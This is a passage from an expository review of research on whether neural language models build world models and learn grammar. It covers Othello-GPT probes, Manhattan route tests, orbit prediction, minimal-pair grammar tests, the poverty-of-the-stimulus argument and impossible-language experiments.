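The non-linear probes left a doubt, because a flexible probe may do some of the work itself. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed it. They found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. The two are related by

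colour = owner × turn

A disc's colour is the product of owner and turn, where owner is 1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, turn is 1 when black moves and −1 when white moves, and colour is 1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can only add weighted quantities, so it cannot compute this product from owner and turn. Linear probes for colour reached about 75 per cent accuracy, while linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6 per cent. Adding the "mine" direction to the activations was enough to flip a disc, with 0.10 mistakes per board compared with 2.72 without it.

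In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, on Othello. They matched the models' internal states to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy without using labelled examples, and found that the models had learned similar features. So the result doesn't depend on one small network.

Researchers who examined the network's neurons in 2024 found that it works out the board using a large collection of local rules. It can't update the board after every move, as a person would, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. One neuron applies roughly this rule: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, count B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule works only for those squares, not for similar lines elsewhere. It is sometimes wrong, but then other rules usually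 outweigh it in later layers.

Other neurons detect arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. There are 1,036 such arrangements, and neurons in just three layers detected about three quarters of them almost perfectly. The researchers could not rule out a compact general method alongside the rules. Nanda and colleagues had also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves before it had computed the complete board. Changing the board late in the game still changed the moves, so the network seems to use both the board and some shortcuts.

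The interventions show that the network uses its representation of the board, however it computes it. The local rules therefore don't imply that the network has no world model, though some people think they do. But a representation built from local rules may well be wrong in rare situations that the rules don't cover, so its consistency needs separate testing.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Predicting legal moves is weak evidence of a consistent map. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all are full. A program that picks a column at random, ignoring the game so far, will make a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, because columns are rarely full.

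*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) bases stricter tests for world models on the Myhill–Nerode theorem from formal language theory. Under this theorem, two situations differ only if some sequence of moves is possible from one but not the other. That sequence may be long, so a test that checks only the next move can miss the difference.

Their compression test takes two histories that lead to the same situation and checks that the model allows the same continuations after both. Their distinction test takes two different situations and looks at the shortest sequences that tell them apart:

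recall = share of the true distinguishing sequences that the model also treats as distinguishing

precision = share of the model's distinguishing sequences that really do distinguish

The model counts as allowing a sequence if it gives every token in it a probability above 1 per cent.

They trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, based on taxi records. Each training sequence contained a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". Some transformers learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes under varying simulated traffic, and some from random walks through the streets. They also tested both versions of Othello-GPT.

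| Training data | Legal next moves | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with traffic | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 94.8% | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random games | 99.99% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

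The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips, and a probe could identify its current intersection 91 per cent of the time. By the usual standards, it had learned the city's layout. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the routes produced by the network trained on random walks, the map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. A map reconstructed from real routes with random errors added at the same rate was much more accurate, so occasional errors don't explain the flaws in the network's map.

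A single stray continuation is enough to fail a pair in the compression test, so a score of 0.50 doesn't mean that half the city is missing. Detours provide more practical evidence. When the researchers replaced 1 per cent of the turns with random legal ones, the shortest-route network's share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent. When they replaced 10 per cent, it fell to 8 per cent. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time when they replaced half its turns.

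By these tests, the original Othello-GPT, trained on random games, has a consistent world model, but the version trained on championship games does not. This is probably because skilled players and taxi drivers choose only a small share of the possible moves and routes, so a network trained on their choices gets few examples of the rest.

### Orbits without gravity

A network might also have a good world model for its original task and fail to use it for a new one. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with planetary orbits. Kepler described the shapes of orbits well enough to predict them, and Newton later found the law of force behind them. The experiment tested whether a network trained only to predict orbits could also get to the law of force.

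They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for.) They then applied what they call an inductive bias probe, which examines how a network generalises from a few examples of a new task. In the version for board games, they give every board a random label of 0 or 1, train the network briefly on 100 examples, and see what it predicts for other games. After repeating this with 100 sets of labels, they compute two scores:

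respecting state = how often predictions agree for two histories with the same board

distinguishing state = 1 − how often predictions agree for two histories with different boards

A network that always answers 1 gets full marks for respecting state and none for distinguishing it, so both scores are needed.

For orbits, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the researchers compared the network with a reference model that was given the true state. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states. They also trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

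F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Software that searches for a formula to fit the network's predictions returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which makes no physical sense. The same software recovered Newton's law from the reference model's predictions.

The network had not learned Newtonian mechanics in a form it could reuse. It may still have had a good model of orbits, because Kepler's ellipses predict positions without using forces, and the original training did not reward knowing the force. Brief retraining might also fail to draw on information that the network has.

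In Othello, training on games left a transformer's score for respecting state at about 0.70 and lowered its score for distinguishing state from 0.84 to 0.62. Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to group boards with the same legal moves, even when the discs were different. The action view would predict this, since only the legal moves mattered in training. This finding also shows that a network can continue games consistently without relying on the board when it learns something else, so good results on the earlier Othello tests don't guarantee good results here.

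### Places and dates in ordinary text

All these networks learned from data about a single small domain. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) studied Llama-2, a family of models that Meta trained on ordinary text. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. For the largest model, R² was 0.91 for places around the world but only 0.36 for places within New York City. Probes that predicted dates from the same model's activations reached 0.84 for the years historical figures died and 0.75 for news headlines.

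The probes, rather than the model, might have learned the geography. If the model recorded only which country a place is in, a probe could learn where each country lies and still predict locations well. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out one country at a time when training the probes. They measured error as the share of other places predicted to be closer to a place's true location than the place itself was. Error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, while random guessing would give 0.5. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong coordinates, which the researchers took as weak evidence that the model had learned some geography.

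Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons that tracked dates. Fixing one neuron's activation at different values changed the decade that a smaller Llama-2 model predicted for a song, a film and a book. They called such maps of space and time ingredients of a world model, but did not claim to have found a model of how things cause one another.

Williams asks whether a language model uses maps like these because they match the world. People tend to mention neighbouring cities together, so word statistics reflect some of the structure of geography. A model might use a map because it matches those statistics, and the map's match with the world would then be a side effect. To rule this out, researchers need to show that the model's processing depends on the relations between its states, and that its success depends on how well those relations fit the world.

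Some evidence supports the dependence on relations. Merullo and colleagues found a vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" inside a model. Adding it in other contexts turned "China" into "Beijing", though it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

Whether a model's fit with the world matters depends on what counts as success. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków, but most people went on writing "Warsaw". A base model that answered "Warsaw" would still be predicting text correctly. Williams argues that a model trained on human preferences would be making a mistake if it gave the same answer, because that training favours answers for being true and helpful. The argument is arguably stronger for models trained on checkable answers, since that training doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

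To separate the two explanations, Williams proposes adjusting a model's activations to fit either the true capitals or the most common pairings in text, such as Australia with Sydney, and seeing which adjustment improves its answers more. Chen and colleagues did part of this in 2023 and found that pushing activations away from a city's true coordinates made two models worse at naming its country. But they didn't test the rival explanation, and they scored base models on whether their answers were true, when Williams's account implies they should have used the probability of the text. It is therefore reasonable to think that Llama-2 uses its maps, but researchers haven't settled whether those maps represent the world or the text.

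### Looking ahead in chess and text games

The best evidence for an offline map comes from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program whose network can suggest a move without any separate search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that have a single best line of play and are hard to judge without considering future moves. They found that the network represents later moves in that line. Patching activations at the squares where those moves would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of current move.

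They did not test whether the network compares different lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, although its look-ahead varies greatly with the position. However, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned preferences can override look-ahead in the same network.

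Looking ahead may be unusually useful in chess, and Jenner and colleagues warn against drawing immediate conclusions about language models. *Unlocking the Future* (2024) examines two language models on Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks described in text. The researchers trained the models further on the task and simplified it by having them fill in blanks, so the experiment provides little evidence about planning that models learn from general text. Claude's choice of "rabbit" before writing the line that ends with it is better evidence about such planning, but choosing a rhyme early is much simpler than working out the consequences of several actions.

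### Tests on current models

In 2024 Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating. But it often judged the same new statement differently after two sets of clues that left the same seatings possible, and it scored only 0.21 on compression, which measures this kind of consistency. GPT-4 is long out of date, and results from 2026 tests are more mixed.

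*Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether probability judgments fit together. If h₁, h₂ and so on are all the possible circumstances, then

P(A) = P(A | h₁) × P(h₁) + P(A | h₂) × P(h₂) + …

If a model puts the chance of a rail strike at 0.3, and the chance of arriving late at 0.9 with a strike and 0.2 without one, it should put the overall chance of arriving late at 0.41. Across seven leading models, this kind of coherence varied about 4.5-fold. Persistent incoherence was a sign that the model was wrong about the question, and was unrelated to how long the model reasoned.

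Keeping track of a situation over time is harder, because errors accumulate, as *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) explains. If each predicted step is 99 per cent likely to be right and errors are independent, a sequence of 100 steps is only 37 per cent likely to be entirely right. In *World Agent* (2026), eight models had to turn the events of a story into correct changes to a simulated world and predict what would happen next. Their scores fell steadily as the researchers removed ready-made structure from the world, and every model did worst at checking causal relations.

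Current language models can also write explicit world models. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), 134 of 135 world models of games passed the validity checks, but only 28 had exactly the same structure as the reference version. Most of the others added structure. For open-ended situations, ten of the eleven valid world models written by Claude involved chance, compared with one of eleven by GPT-5.6 Sol. A world model with a different structure may still predict events correctly, so these differences aren't all mistakes.

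A model written in this way can be run ahead of events, which makes it an offline map, but the map is in the text rather than in the network's activations. Whether the language model "contains" it depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the system. The boundary may not matter much in practice, but it does matter to anyone who wants to infer from good planning that the network itself has an internal map.

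### From small networks to general models

Othello-GPT shows that predicting tokens can lead a network to build and use a map of something its training data never describes. This refutes the claim that text prediction can never produce more than surface statistics. People often cite Othello-GPT as evidence that ChatGPT or Claude has a model of the world, but it does not establish that.

The inference from Othello to general language models is much less secure. Othello has 64 squares and exact rules, the moves completely determine the board, and the network was trained on 20 million games. Ordinary text leaves out most of the world and is sometimes false. Even within Othello, the consistent map appeared after training on random games but not after training on championship games. Ordinary text is probably more like the championship games, because people write about what interests them and rarely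 cover every possibility.

The failures don't necessarily carry over to general models either. The taxi networks learned about Manhattan only from directions, while a general model has read descriptions of the same streets written for many purposes and has to answer many kinds of questions about them. That makes it more likely to learn a map that works for more than one task. It can also write down intermediate steps, which the taxi networks could not. A model may well have a consistent map of chess and a patchy one of Manhattan, so researchers have to test each domain separately, using both typical questions and unfamiliar sequences of steps that lead to familiar situations.

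## What models know about grammar

In 1957 Noam Chomsky argued that being grammatical is not the same as being probable. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is nonsense but grammatical, while the same words in reverse order, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", are ungrammatical. Neither sentence was likely to have ever been used, so a statistical model of the time would have treated both as equally remote from English. For decades many linguists held that only formal rules could describe grammar, and that no learner could acquire those rules from data alone.

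The models Chomsky had in mind counted short sequences of words, so they had no basis for estimating the probability of a new sequence. A model that groups similar words together does not have this problem. In 2000 Fernando Pereira trained a simple model of this kind on newspaper text, and it assigned Chomsky's grammatical sentence a probability about 200,000 times that of the reversed one.

In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply to 25 commentaries on their earlier article about linguistics and language models. They think many critics still rely on what they call the "String Statistics Strawman", the argument that language models can't capture grammar because they learn from the statistics of word strings, which Chomsky showed can't capture it. It is a mistake to treat what a system learns from as a limit on what it can represent. Children learn language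 from sound, but nobody concludes that they can represent only patterns of sound.

The debate about grammar involves three claims that need different evidence:

- **Unlearnability.** No learner can acquire syntax from data alone, even in principle.
- **Innateness.** Children can acquire syntax only because they are born with constraints specific to language.
- **Explanation.** Language models explain how human language works.

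If even one network learned syntax from text, that would refute the claim that syntax cannot be learned from data. Children might still need innate knowledge of syntax, because they hear far less language than a large model reads. A network could also learn syntax so differently from people that it explained nothing about them.

### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair consists of two sentences that differ in a single feature, which makes one grammatical and the other ungrammatical. In a well-known type of test, the model reads "The keys to the cabinet" and passes if

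P("are" | "The keys to the cabinet") > P("is" | "The keys to the cabinet")

A model passes a test of verb agreement if it gives the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one. Both probabilities can be small, since many other words could come next. If "are" is correct and gets 0.06 while "is" gets 0.02, the model passes with odds of three to one. A model that matched verbs to the nearest noun would fail, as it would on the sentences that researchers gave BERT. When the correct and incorrect versions differ somewhere other than the verb, researchers compare the probabilities of the whole sentences.

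This test is compatible with Chomsky's point. A grammatical sentence about an obscure topic may well be less probable than an ungrammatical one about the weather. But the sentences in a minimal pair share almost all their words, so rare words lower the probability of both about equally.

Researchers have built large collections of such pairs, including BLiMP for English. Millière and Buckner conclude from many studies of this kind that modern models' predictions are sensitive to abstract syntactic structure, including relations between distant words.

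When sentences aren't compared in matched pairs, probability is a poor guide to grammar. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of probability, in eight models. Ungrammatical sentences were about as surprising as sentences that were odd in context, and less surprising than sentences with odd meanings. So no level of surprisal marks a sentence as ungrammatical. Chomsky would have predicted this, but it doesn't show that models fail to distinguish bad grammar from odd meaning. A model could represent the two separately and still lower a sentence's probability for either reason. To find out whether it does represent them separately, researchers have to look at its activations.

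### Asking a model or reading its probabilities

Researchers can also ask a model directly whether a sentence is grammatical. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models, including an early ChatGPT, whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct in English. Half the sentences were correct, and the researchers asked about each one ten times. The models were right 57 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. They answered yes 75 per cent of the time, and none did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. They also often changed their answers when asked again. Dentella and colleagues argue that anyone who has learned the rule behind "I ate an apple" should consistently reject "I eated an apple".

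In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024), Hu, Mahowald and colleagues turned the same 80 sentences into minimal pairs and compared the probabilities models gave the two sentences in each pair. The models now scored at or near 100 per cent on every type of sentence except those with clauses nested inside clauses, such as "The trophy that the athlete who the club hired was stolen", which lacks a verb for "athlete". People also scored slightly below chance on this type, at 47 per cent. In general, the less surprising a sentence was compared with its partner, the more people accepted it (the correlations for two models were −0.74 and −0.67).

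Hu and colleagues also repeated the original test with the exact instructions given to the human participants, which were to answer with one of two letters. The bias towards yes disappeared in three of the four models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people, but two older models stayed near chance, so the wording doesn't explain every failure. Some of the human answers marked wrong are also debatable. "Gary still perhaps drives to work" is ungrammatical according to the answer key, but 43 per cent of participants accepted it.

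A model asked whether a sentence is grammatically correct also has to know what "grammatically correct" means, an extra demand like those in Hu and Frank's tests of smaller models. Gary Lupyan notes in his commentary *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) that base models seem unable to make explicit judgements, although their probabilities reflect grammaticality. Minimal pairs are also easier because the model only has to rank two sentences, not decide whether a single sentence is acceptable. High scores on minimal pairs therefore show that a model is sensitive to a rule, but not that it would reliably reject a violation.

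Later work suggests that some of the remaining disagreement is about which answers are correct. Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better*, asked 120 people to rate seven sentences that Dentella and others had used as examples of models' mistakes. On six of the seven, the average rating went against the linguists' verdict. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.60, and at 0.89 when the prompt told it to answer as a linguist who studies how people use language. When told to answer as an expert in Chomsky's tradition, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each agreed with the linguists' verdict on five of the seven. Seven sentences are too few to put much weight on the exact correlations, but the results show that a model's stated judgement depends partly on whose standard it is applying.

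Critics have also set harder questions, such as whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical if "glart" is both a name for a group of aliens and a verb meaning to please. Futrell and Mahowald, who are professional linguists, weren't sure how to answer. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer the critics intended and added that the answer would change if the verb's subject and object were reversed, as they are in Spanish "me gusta". As Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge, a single prompt is weak evidence. But failure on such questions was never a good reason to deny that a model knows ordinary grammar, since most fluent speakers would fail too.

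### Which rule does a network learn?

The training data of a model trained on trillions of words may include something close to any test sentence. Researchers therefore study how networks handle new kinds of sentences by training small ones on text that fits two rules, then testing them on sentences where the rules give different answers.

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, did this for several tasks. One was to turn statements into questions:

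- My walrus does move the dogs that do wait.
- Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?

A learner could correctly turn a simple statement into a yes/no question by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front (a linear rule) or by moving the main verb's auxiliary (a hierarchical rule, because it depends on how words group into phrases). The rules give different results for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move". The linear rule gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?", and the hierarchical rule gives the correct "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?"

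Earlier experiments had trained networks to produce only the question, and the networks generally didn't learn the hierarchical rule. Ahuja and colleagues found that the result depended on the training objective. Transformers trained to predict every token, in the statement as well as the question, followed the hierarchical rule about 75 per cent of the time on average, and some training runs reached 100 per cent. None of the four other objectives consistently led transformers to follow the rule across the tasks.

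They tested agreement in a similar way. The training sentences included "my zebra by the yak swims", where the verb agrees with both the subject and the nearest noun. (Millière and Buckner describe the subjects and verbs in this training text as always adjacent, which isn't quite right.) They then tested whether the network would continue "my zebra by the yaks" with "swims" or "swim". It chose the correct form almost every time after training on 50,000 sentences built from 120 patterns, but only about half the time when the 50,000 sentences were built from 12 patterns. A network that always matched the verb to the nearest noun would have scored zero, so this one wasn't consistently following either that rule or the rule of matching the verb to the subject.

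Why would variety favour the hierarchical rule? Ahuja and colleagues suggest that this rule belongs to the simplest grammar for the text as a whole. To make this precise, they compared grammars by their probability given the data:

log P(grammar | data) = log P(grammar) + log P(data | grammar) + constant

The first term on the right is higher for simpler grammars, which have fewer symbols and rules. The second is higher for grammars that fit the data better. The table leaves out the constant, which is the same for all grammars. Totals closer to zero are better.

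| Grammar | Simplicity (120 patterns) | Fit (120 patterns) | Total (120 patterns) | Total (12 patterns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases, agreement with the subject | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −203 |
| No phrases, agreement with the nearest noun | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
| A list of the patterns | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −311 |
| Any word can follow any other | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −172 |

With 120 patterns, the phrase-based grammar has the best total. It needs 38 rules, compared with 63 for the nearest-noun grammar, because the same description of a noun phrase covers both subjects and objects. With 12 patterns, there is too little structure to justify either grammar, and the one that allows any order has the best total.

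The networks behaved as this analysis predicts, but the comparison covers only two datasets and uses grammars that the researchers mostly wrote by hand. It also doesn't show that a network computes anything like these totals.

The network that learned to form questions contained both rules for much of its training. When it got only 30 per cent of the new questions right, the researchers could switch off some attention heads and leave a network that got all of them right. Switching off a different set left a network that got none of the new questions right but still handled familiar sentences perfectly. Using the same procedure, the researchers found neither rule in networks with random weights. So the network already had an ability that its score didn't reflect, as did the small networks that learned to add.

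### Questions, clefts and gaps

The experiment that erased grammatical number from BERT showed that a model can depend on a grammatical property to choose a verb. Linguists are often more interested in whether different constructions share one underlying structure. In "I wonder what the lion ate", the word "what" is understood as the object of "ate", although it comes earlier. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after "ate" the gap. The sentence "It was the gazelle that the lion ate" looks different but also has a filler and a gap, and most theories treat the two constructions alike.

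Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether models treat them alike too. They used Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and seven constructions. After "I know who the man liked", a model should expect a full stop, because "who" fills the gap. After "I know that the man liked", it should expect an object such as "him". The researchers looked for a single direction a, of length 1, that carries this difference. They then replaced the part of one sentence's activation b that lies along a with the corresponding part from another sentence's activation s:

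b′ = b + (a · s − a · b) a

If a direction found using questions also worked on "It was clear that the man liked", the model would now expect a full stop after "liked", as if the sentence had a filler.

The directions that the researchers found using some constructions also changed the model's predictions for constructions they had left out. The effect was much larger than on two unrelated tasks, one of which was subject-verb agreement. This result is more convincing than a successful swap within one construction, because linear mappings can find features that a model doesn't use, such as the supposed link between gender and verb number in Pythia, and a coincidental direction would be less likely to work in sentences with a different form.

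The shared structure is less abstract than the one in most linguistic theories. Transfer was stronger when both fillers were animate ("who") or both were inanimate ("what"), a difference that the usual account of these constructions ignores. Directions tended to transfer from common constructions to rarer ones. Directions from one-clause sentences transferred only weakly to two-clause sentences, such as those where someone says that the man liked the boy. This limit matters most, because in human grammar a filler and its gap can be several clauses apart.

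Together with the results on agreement, this is strong evidence against the claim that grammar can't be learned from text alone. Networks with no built-in grammar have learned from text to use relations between distant words, and interventions show that they rely on internal states that encode these relations.

### The poverty of the stimulus

The best-known argument for innateness is the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Following Millière and Buckner, it has four premises and a conclusion:

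1. The language that children hear is compatible with many different grammars.
2. The correct grammar is not simpler or more natural than the others in any obvious sense, so a general-purpose learner has no reliable basis for choosing it.
3. Children nevertheless acquire the correct grammar reliably, without making the errors that the other grammars would produce.
4. They do so without explicit correction.
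5. So children must have innate constraints, specific to language, that guide them to the correct grammar.

The walrus questions are a version of the classic example. Children may rarely hear questions that rule out moving the first auxiliary, yet they supposedly never try it.

The experiments by Ahuja and colleagues bear mainly on the second premise. If the hierarchical grammar is the simplest one for a varied body of text, a learner with a general preference for simplicity could favour it without any constraint specific to language. Amy Perfors and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2011 using speech addressed to children and an idealised learner. The networks fit the third premise less well. They mastered the training sentences long before they extended the hierarchical rule to new ones, and in between they mostly behaved as if they followed the linear rule. If children never go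 through such a stage, they must learn differently in some respect.

Large commercial models add little to the evidence on whether children hear too little language to learn grammar from it alone, because a learner with vastly more evidence can't refute the argument that the child's is too poor. Marin's training text is well over a hundred thousand times as much language as a child hears. The kind of evidence differs too, since a child hears speech in situations where people are looking at things and doing things.

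### Training on as much language as a child hears

Some researchers therefore train models on amounts of text closer to what a child hears. The BabyLM project provides collections that include a good deal of transcribed speech and run up to about 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear by early adolescence. Researchers can also remove particular constructions from such data and test whether a model learns them from indirect evidence, which nobody could do with a child.

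The kind of language a model is trained on matters as well as the amount. Aaron Mueller and Tal Linzen found in 2023 that transformers came to prefer hierarchical rules when trained on either Wikipedia or speech addressed to children, but needed far fewer words of the child-directed speech. This counts somewhat against the idea that children's evidence about grammar is unusually poor, though the finding concerns only a general preference, not all of English syntax.

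In 2024, Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir tested language models on rarer constructions, including the parasitic gap, as in "Which report did you file without reading?", where "reading" can lack an object only because "file" lacks one too. They also tested sentences like "What did Kim cook and Lee eat?", where "what" is the object of both "cook" and "eat". According to Boguraev and colleagues' summary, models trained on small bodies of text struggled to learn these constructions unless the researchers added enough examples.

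These failures support the first two premises for the networks that Lan and colleagues tested. The added examples show that the networks could learn the pattern and that the obstacle was at least partly a lack of data. But a different learner without innate grammar might do better with the same text, so failure by one type of network doesn't establish that children need innate constraints. Success would be more informative, because a network that learned these patterns from only as much language as a child gets would show that a learner can learn them without constraints specific to language, though children might still have such constraints.

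### Impossible languages

Innate constraints would also explain why some conceivable languages don't exist. No known language forms questions by reversing the sentence, or puts a verb's ending exactly four words after the verb. In 2023 Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that systems like ChatGPT are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". On this argument, if models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones, they can't explain why human languages are the way they are.

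Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, put this to the test by training GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on English and on altered versions of it. They measured learning by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token:

perplexity = exp(average loss)

A model that always gives ten possible next tokens equal probability has a perplexity of 10, and lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity was lowest for English throughout training. It was much higher when the words of each sentence were shuffled, and closer to that of English when words were shuffled only within small groups. Reversing sentences made less difference.

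In the versions with counting rules, a separate marker showed whether the verb was singular or plural. "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" became "He clean S his very messy bookshelf" in the control version and "He clean his very messy bookshelf S" in the version that placed the marker four words after the verb. Overall perplexity hardly differed between these versions, but GPT-2 predicted the marker better when it came right after the verb. It still learned the counting rules, and interventions showed that it tracked the subject's number in much the same way in every version.

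Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that these comparisons don't set impossible languages against languages based on phrases. In the marker example, putting the marker directly after the verb requires no knowledge of phrases, because it is a counting rule with a count of zero. The version that counts four words may be harder because the marker is further away. Kallini and colleagues themselves suggest that GPT-2 more easily learns languages in which words that predict each other are close together. That is a real similarity to human languages, but a much weaker one than a bias toward hierarchical rules would be.

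*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) extended the test to nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, with six alterations of each. The real language had lower average perplexity in 28 of the 54 comparisons, when chance would give 27. Perplexity also varied much more between languages than between a language and its altered versions, so real and altered Russian were both harder than real and altered English. Ziv and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 doesn't separate possible from impossible languages.

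Counting wins gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one, and many of the learning curves almost coincided. One alteration only swapped the first and third words of each sentence, which leaves most of the text easy to predict. But the study still conflicts with the earlier one on shuffled English, and nobody has fully explained why. Ziv and colleagues used different tokenization and training settings. They accept that such choices could affect the result, but say that a good measure of how easy a language is to learn shouldn't depend on them. Results for reversed text also differ between studies. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a final loss of 0.83 for GPT-2 on natural language and 1.81 on a reversed version, a far larger gap than Kallini and colleagues found for reversal, though each figure comes from a single training run.

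Newer models handle most of the altered languages well. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, compared GPT-2 with models of up to 14 billion weights. On the language that requires counting four words, GPT-2's perplexity was 33 per cent higher than on the control, while the largest model's was only 1 per cent higher. On randomly shuffled sentences, the largest model's perplexity was still 39 per cent higher than on the control.

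Jia and colleagues attribute the improvement to size, but given their numbers, it may have another explanation. Even the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion weights, had a gap of only 2 per cent on the counting language. The newer models had also completed ordinary pretraining before they saw the altered text. A model that knows English well may need only to learn how the altered version differs from it, much as an adult can learn Pig Latin. Its success is therefore little evidence of which languages it could have learned from scratch.

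People can learn some impossible languages too. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2003 experiment in which participants learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. People on the other side of the debate often cite the same experiment, because participants seemed to use different brain regions for the two languages. Either way, the ability to learn an impossible language doesn't rule out humanlike grammar.

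Using Ziv and colleagues' result to defend innateness also creates a tension. If GPT-2 really has none of the biases that shape human languages, then it didn't need them to learn whatever syntax it learned from ordinary text.

### Do language models explain human language?

In 2023 Steven Piantadosi argued that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language because they learn syntax from data without built-in grammar. He proposed treating the models as serious theories of language. The paper drew several replies, including *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023). Piantadosi has good grounds for rejecting the claim that syntax can't be learned from data without built-in grammar. But a theory of language should explain why people accept one sentence and reject another, and a model's billions of weights don't explain that until someone works out what they compute.

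The philosopher Gabe Dupre raised a different difficulty in 2021. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition study competence, but models learn from text, which is performance and so also reflects limited memory, slips and the topics people care about. A model could therefore predict text very well without separating grammar from the other influences on the text. This is a good reason not to infer humanlike competence from low loss or fluent prose. It is a weaker objection to the evidence from interventions on agreement and on fillers and gaps, which identify a grammatical relation inside the model and show what depends on it.

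Futrell and Mahowald take a position between these. They hold that linguistic theory still gives the best account of human grammar, and that models can't replace it. They see models as a working example of another system that learned language, which researchers can inspect and retrain as they like. They think this example shows that the biases a learner needs may be soft preferences, such as a preference for nearby words to predict each other, instead of strict rules about which grammars are possible. These preferences could still be innate, and some could be specific to language.

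Philip Resnik doubts that a system that learned language from text would work like us. If aliens learned to write English by reading everything ever published, he asks, why expect their brains to resemble ours? Futrell and Mahowald reply that the aliens would be worth studying even if they were different, just as a scientist who studies how dolphins catch prey by echolocation could learn from sharks, which sense electric fields. This is a reason to study models, but showing that people use the same mechanisms would also take evidence from people.

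Futrell and Mahowald think the success of language models favours the tradition that explains language by patterns of use, because that tradition produced the models. Tom McCoy points out that the models may have succeeded by learning the structures that Chomsky's followers describe. Futrell and Mahowald agree that this is possible, and say it would be a striking victory for those linguists if a learner with so little built in arrived at their grammar on its own.

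## Combining familiar parts in new ways

People who know a language can tell which sentences are grammatical and work out what new sentences mean. Productivity is the ability to produce and understand a practically unlimited number of sentences using a limited stock of words and rules. Systematicity is the link between the ability to understand one sentence and the ability to understand related ones. For example, anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". The usual explanation for both is compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. Many philosophers think thoughts are compositional too, since someone who can think that Jerry loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Jerry.

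### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In 1988 Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain these features of the mind. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Human thought is systematic. Nobody has a mind that can think that Jerry loves Paul but not that Paul loves Jerry.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
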